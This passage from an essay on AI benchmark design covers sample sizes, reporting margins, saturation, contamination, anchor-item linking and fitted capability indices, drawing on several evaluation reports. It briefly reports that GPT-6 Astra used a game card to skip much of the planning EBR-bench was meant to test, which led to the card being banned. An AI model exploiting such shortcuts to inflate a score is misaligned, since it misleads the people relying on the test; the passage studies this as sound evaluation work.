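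The same method can remove rare cases. Bean and colleagues didn't test this, but it follows from how items are selected. The method keeps the item nearest the centre of each group, which is a typical one. The 16 scales appear to leave out atypicality, so a strange item can be grouped with many familiar ones that have similar demands, and then dropped. If 20 of the 28,659 items tested a rare situation, even a random selection of 72 would have only about a 5% chance of including any of them. Losing all 20 would change the full score by at most 0.07 points, so dropping them would barely affect how well the method predicts that score.

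If a rare item did represent its group, it would stand for about 400 others, so one unusual failure would distort the total. Importance sampling instead runs many rare inputs and gives each a small weight. A designer should therefore use item selection only within the ordinary axes and keep every item in the long-tail probes.

### Rules for size, repetition and reporting

The designer should decide which claims the suite has to support before choosing the number of items. These figures assume that the items are independent and that each is run once. The first four rows also assume a success rate near 50%.

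| Claim | Approximate minimum |
|---|---|
| One axis score, to within 10 points | 100 items |
| One axis score, to within 5 points | 400 items |
| Gap between two chosen axes, to within 10 points | 200 items on each |
| Gap between two chosen axes, to within 5 points | 770 items on each |
| Failure rate below 1% | 300 trials with no failures |
| Failure rate below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 trials with no failures |
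| Failure rate near 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of a tenth | 10 million random trials |

If items share passages, templates or source documents, the designer should add new groups before adding items to existing ones. A pilot with about four runs per item can show how much of the variance comes from differences between runs. Once that variance is small compared with the variance between items, the remaining budget is better spent on new items. For rare failures, repeated runs of the same input can't replace a wider range of inputs.

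Every axis score should come with its margin of error, the number of items and groups, the number of runs and the temperature. An author who claims that a system is better on one axis than another should give a margin for that gap, and a wider one if they picked the gap because it was the largest in the profile. Comparisons between systems should use item-by-item differences. Before describing axes as distinct abilities, the designer should apply Haberman's test, taking its sampling error into account, or simulate data from a single ability with the same number of systems and items.

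If a long-tail probe finds no failures, the report should give an upper limit on the failure rate, such as "below 1% with 95% confidence", rather than zero. If the tester searched for failures, the report should also describe the full set of possible inputs, how many runs the search used, how many different kinds of failure it found and whether the rate is for single answers or votes. Part of the budget should always go to random inputs from the whole set, so that failures outside the known clusters have some chance of appearing.

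## Can a suite stay fixed while models improve?

A suite that never changes makes it easy to compare systems tested in different years, but it becomes less informative as models improve. Designers who plan from the start to replace items can keep the meaning of a score steady for longer than the original items stay useful.

### What has to be frozen

A tester who compares a 2026 score with a 2028 score assumes that only the system has changed. That holds only if both tests use the same items, prompts, tools, time and token budgets, graders and scoring code.

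Scores can also depend on less obvious conditions, such as the type of processor used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the company's pre-release tests, describes a test in which a model tries to make a small language model train faster. Anthropic had let the test run on whatever type of processor was available. When it repeated the test on a single type, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average speedup rose from 22-fold to 36-fold, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed near 30-fold. Sonnet moved ahead of Opus although neither model had changed. Chance variation between runs may explain part of the difference.

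If several conditions change at once, it is hard to tell what caused a difference in scores. In December 2024, OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, but an independent test the following April gave about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version and that the problem set had changed between the two tests.

First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI on research problems, changed three conditions between its first two rounds. Harvard FAS reported in June 2026 that the page limit for the human proofs rose from five to eight, the time allowed for the AI systems fell from a week to 24 hours, and the researchers ran the queries themselves instead of leaving this to AI companies. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best model in the second round got six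 or seven of the ten problems basically right. This is useful evidence about the models of June 2026, but we would learn little about progress by comparing it with the first round.

Test conditions can change even when the budget is fixed. When Epoch AI tests models on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours. If prices halve, $300 buys twice as much computation. A budget in tokens doesn't depend on prices, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. The designer has to decide whether to hold dollars, tokens or computation constant.

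A suite graded by a language model can't keep the same grader indefinitely, because companies eventually withdraw old versions. Testers should store every answer in full so that they can regrade old and new answers with the same model. They can also regrade the stored answers if they find a scoring mistake. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that its results on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, might not match earlier ones because it had found correct solutions marked as wrong.

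A suite that stays fixed keeps its errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. To keep using the old results in its capability index, Epoch AI rescales them so that the highest score possible on the flawed version counts as 100%. With an error rate of 43%, an old score of 40% becomes 40/57, or about 70%. The rescaling assumes that no model got credit for a flawed problem. If a model has scores on both versions, the index uses only the new one.

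### How a frozen suite loses information

A benchmark separates systems only while they score in the middle of its range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that models improve too quickly to stay there long. On a logistic curve, the same gain in ability that raises a score from 50% to 73% raises a score of 95% to only 98%. On an axis with 100 items, that second gain is three items, which could easily be noise.

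Saturation can therefore make progress seem to slow down. Suppose a system makes this gain on all ten axes of a suite, starting from 95% on four of them and 50% on the other six. Its composite score rises by 15 points. The same gain would have added 23 points if the system had started from 50% on every axis.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* declared the usual recipe for reasoning benchmarks obsolete. The recipe was text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer within several hours. GPQA, a set of expert science questions, had lasted unusually long but was now clearly saturated. Claude Mythos scored 80% on GraphWalks, a test of keeping track of a lot of information at once, where earlier models had scored below 40%. Models had also come close to the human average on SimpleBench, which tests for careless mistakes in common-sense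 reasoning.

Saturation is especially harmful to tests designed to rule out an ability. Anthropic used to give its models a set of AI research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't greatly accelerate research. Claude Mythos 5 passed the top human threshold on all but one of the tasks. Passing doesn't show that a model can do a researcher's job, so the company no longer relies on the tasks in its risk assessment.

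Faulty items can also make a benchmark look saturated. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix software, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a system that always wrote correct code might score no more than about 84%.

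Contamination gets worse with time as people publish and discuss a test's answers, and it raises scores without raising ability. Training aimed at the test may produce a real improvement, but perhaps only on tasks of that kind. One way to check for contamination is to compare the dates of the solutions with those of a model's training data. By October 29, 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the Erdős problems in Epoch AI's set, and all the solutions were newer than the training data of every model tested so far. This check will stop working for these 17 problems once models train on later data.

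### A probe that aged in three months

Long-tail probes also become outdated, even when they use a task that developers have probably ignored. EBR-bench tests whether a system gets better at Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness, by playing it repeatedly. In the part of the game that the test uses, a player can complete up to 21 objectives, and an experienced person needs two to four hours to play it once. The game relies mainly on cards, so poor vision is unlikely to explain a failure.

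Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 1, 2026) found that models learned very little from replaying a board game. They played it 10 or 30 times and could take notes, but their scores stayed roughly flat and far below an expert's 20 objectives. A major weakness was taking too much "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. Experts took about 0.6 fatigue per round, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1, and random play took 3.5. This gave the models about 8 rounds a day, versus the expert's 15. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

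That summer, 13 people completed the same test. The researchers paid a bonus for completing at least 10 objectives, a level they labelled "better than AI". Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by the release of GPT-6 Astra that autumn, frontier models averaged above the median person and occasionally matched the best.

A higher score doesn't prove that a model is learning, since it may have started out better. To check this, the researchers compared runs of ten playthroughs with runs of only two. In July, the extra practice made no difference or hurt performance. By October, in one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models completed two or three more. The probe's original conclusion was therefore out of date, as were its scores.

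The test also changed during these months:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 1 | Average score over the last 20% of playthroughs |
| 2 | July 27 | Best of the last two playthroughs; more runs per model; later compaction |
| 3 | August 11 | Two compaction settings for each model, with the better result reported |
| 4 | September 22 | One card banned; one compaction setting per model; fewer runs |

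Compaction replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary when the session reaches a set length. Compacting earlier strongly affected some models' scores. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower, which changed the gap between them by about 25 points.

Taking the better of two playthroughs also raises scores. If a model's results vary with a standard deviation of two objectives, its better result will on average be about 1.1 objectives, or 5 percentage points, above its mean. Epoch AI warns that results from versions 1 and 2 aren't directly comparable.

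The researchers banned the card because GPT-6 Astra had used it to avoid much of the planning that the game was meant to test. They found that the ban made no significant difference to several other leading models, so it probably doesn't affect most comparisons between models. The comparison with people is less reliable because the best human player had also relied on the card, and the models now play under a stricter rule than that player did.

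### Replacing items without losing the scale

Keeping items private is the simplest defence against contamination, and many probes are already secret by design. As with probes, though, outsiders can't check private items for errors, and the items become less private each time a tester sends them to an AI company.

A reserve form is a second set of items, matched to the first in content and difficulty, that the designer keeps unused. Like the private part of a split probe, it can reveal whether the items in use have leaked. It roughly doubles the cost of writing items. The designer also has to confirm that the two forms match by trying both out, preferably on people or on open models running on private computers.

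Anchor items appear in both an old and a new version of a test so that testers can link the two sets of scores. Suppose the first version of an axis has 200 items of equal difficulty, and system X gets 60% of them right. The second version keeps 50 of them as anchors and adds 150 harder ones. System Y takes only the second version and gets 80% of the anchors and 50% of the new items right, for a total of 57.5%. Y's total is slightly lower than X's, but Y did much better on the anchors.

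To link the versions, set the difficulty of the old items at zero and convert each success rate p on them into an ability:

ability = ln(p / (1 − p))

This gives X an ability of 0.41 and Y an ability of 1.39. Because Y gets half the new items right, their difficulty must also be 1.39. The logistic curve then predicts that X would get 27% of them right. The predicted scores are marked as estimates:

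| | Old items | New items | Total on version 1 | Total on version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 60% | 27% (estimate) | 60% | 35% (estimate) |
| System Y | 80% | 50% | 80% (estimate) | 57.5% |

The link's precision depends on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors, Y's estimated score on version 1 has a 95% range of about 67% to 89%. Each axis needs its own anchors, so a ten-axis suite would need 500 for even this modest precision. Errors also accumulate across versions. If the links have independent errors of the same size, the standard error after four links is twice that of one link.

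Leaked anchors are worse than other leaked items because they distort the whole scale. If Y had seen the anchors in training and got 90% right, its estimated ability would be 2.20. The new items would then seem harder than they are, and every later system that took them would seem more capable than it is. The designer should keep anchors private and drop any that suddenly become much easier than the rest.

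Testers can also link the old and new versions of a suite by running old systems on the new version. This takes computing time, and it is impossible once companies have withdrawn those systems.

Adding harder items works especially well on a scale defined by a rubric. A designer could extend ADeLe beyond level 5 by defining level 6 and writing items for it. The scores of weak systems should hardly change, but those of strong systems could change a lot because they had been extrapolated from easier items.

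Finding harder items is expensive. Epoch AI recommends departing from older benchmarks in at least one way, by including images, setting longer tasks, accepting answers that are hard to grade, or choosing problems that no person has solved. In one informal test with images, its researchers laid out the parts of a piece of flat-pack furniture and asked which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models got about 40% right. For answers that are hard to grade, Epoch AI suggests using judges who already assess human work, as the International Mathematical Olympiad did with AI solutions in 2025.

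In a multi-axis suite, these changes can alter what an axis measures. If the new reasoning items include pictures, a system with poor vision will lose marks for reasoning. A system that reasons well but makes occasional slips can fail longer items. The designer should rate how much each new item demands of other abilities and reject any item that depends mainly on one of them.

Eventually a test has to be retired. In July 2026, Anthropic dropped CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, because it considered the test saturated. Three months earlier, the company had reported a new high of 83% on it. ExploitGym, one of the tests added to the company's cybersecurity suite, has a harder task, turning a known vulnerability into a working attack, so its scores can't simply continue the CyberGym series. Results from models that have taken both tests provide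 a rough link between them.

Scheduled retirement makes this less disruptive. For example, the designer could announce that a set of items will be replaced once three leading systems score above 90%, and run the old and new sets side by side for a year. Without an overlap, new models have no scores on the old tests, which is the weakness of the "Legacy QA" axis in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026).

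### Why a fitted index moves

An index can combine a changing set of tests, but its past scores may then change. The Epoch Capabilities Index fits all its models and benchmarks together, so new results may slightly shift a model's score even when the model's own results haven't changed, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

The choice of units adds to this. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers rescale the raw capabilities from each fit to keep Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If C is a model's raw capability, the conversion is:

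index = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

Suppose the raw values are 1.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.0 for GPT-5 and 2.5 for a newer model, which gives the newer model an index of 160. If new results raise the estimate for GPT-5 to 2.1, the newer model's index falls to 157.3, even though nobody has retested it and its raw value is still 2.5.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the company's own version of the index, based on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks was the largest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the model's strengths. Few benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview, so its score had wide error bars. Anthropic's scores can't be compared directly with the public ones because only a few models and tests link the two sets of results.

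In its June system card, Anthropic added that it refits the whole index each time, so new values don't exactly match old ones. It described the shifts as well within its error bars, but those were about four points either way, and Mythos 5 led the best version of Mythos Preview by only 2.4 points (161.3 to 158.9). Comparing one model's score from the April fit with the other's from the June fit could therefore give a misleading gap. Readers should compare models within one fit, and publishers should date each fit and recalculate older models' scores in it.

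The ADeLe Team objects to such indices, as it does to factor analysis, because they depend on the models and benchmarks in the data. It cites the Mythos card in support, but the card is better evidence of dependence on benchmarks than of dependence on models. The card reports that the estimated speed-up in progress was relatively stable when the company removed groups of models or families of benchmarks, although the size of the speed-up varied considerably across its wider checks.

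### A renewable supply of games

Another approach is to give up fixed items. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) argues that static benchmarks saturate too quickly and cover too little. It proposes testing systems on samples from all the games that people might design and enjoy, and comparing the systems with people given the same amount of play. People keep inventing games, and games draw on many abilities, so the supply should be endless and varied.

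The researchers began with games from Apple's App Store and the gaming platform Steam that had at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. They used a language model to select those that were quick to play and easy to score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then programmed simplified versions, which people played and corrected. Each game took about half an hour to produce. Three people rated how heavily each game relied on each of seven abilities, including memory, planning and working out unstated rules. The researchers published 10 of the 100 games in the first set and kept the rest private.

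Seven models and 106 people played for two minutes of game time. The games paused every second so that the models could choose their moves. Even so, the best model reached only 8.5% of the human median (geometric mean across games). On 30–40% of the games, models made almost no progress. They did worst on games that required a lot of memory, planning or rule learning. Slow reactions probably weren't the main reason, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games.

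The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now old, so these scores don't describe current systems. The size of the gap also depends on the researchers' decision to raise every score below 1% of the human median to 1%. If a model scored zero on 35% of the games and 20% of the human median on the rest, its geometric mean would be about 7% with that minimum and about 3% with a minimum of 0.1%.

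New games prevent a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on the same kind of task. If researchers can make a game in half an hour, a developer can make thousands for training. The current set is also mostly casual games, which don't involve long projects or complex social situations.

Each game's human median serves as the common reference, so scores can be compared over time. Designers then don't have to preserve old items, but they do have to recruit new players. In the first study, each game had only about 11 players, so the medians were imprecise, and a later batch with more skilled players would make the models look worse. New games can keep replacing old ones only if the rules for choosing games, recruiting people and scoring stay fixed. A designer could also use both a fixed set with anchors to track progress and a fresh batch each year to check whether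 the gains carry over.

### The bare model or the whole system?

Fixed conditions are hardest to define when the system being tested includes its own tools. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test whole systems, partly because testing the bare model is becoming impractical. Companies often don't disclose how a system works, and its components may be hard to separate. They add that the human brain also has modules with different but interconnected functions, so AI systems aren't unusual in this respect.

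An audit of EBR-bench suggested using one compaction method for every model. Epoch AI declined because in practice people would use each company's own method. That is a strong argument if the aim is to find out what users will get, but it also means a company can change the test conditions without telling the tester. If a company updates its method, a later test of the same model will no longer test the same system.

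Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show how far a system's score can differ from the model's ability. Anthropic built both on the same model, but Fable's safeguards pass many cybersecurity requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on those tasks, while Mythos does far better. A profile of Fable would show a low cybersecurity score because of the safeguards, and that score could jump suddenly if Anthropic relaxed them.

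Removing all the tools doesn't fully solve this, because fixed software designed for older models may hold back newer ones. The best solution is to run two series. In one, every model uses the same simple software, tools and budgets, which makes it easier to attribute a change in score to the model. In the other, each system uses its own tools, and the tester records the date, version and settings. If running both series on every item is too expensive, the second can use a random sample of items from each axis.
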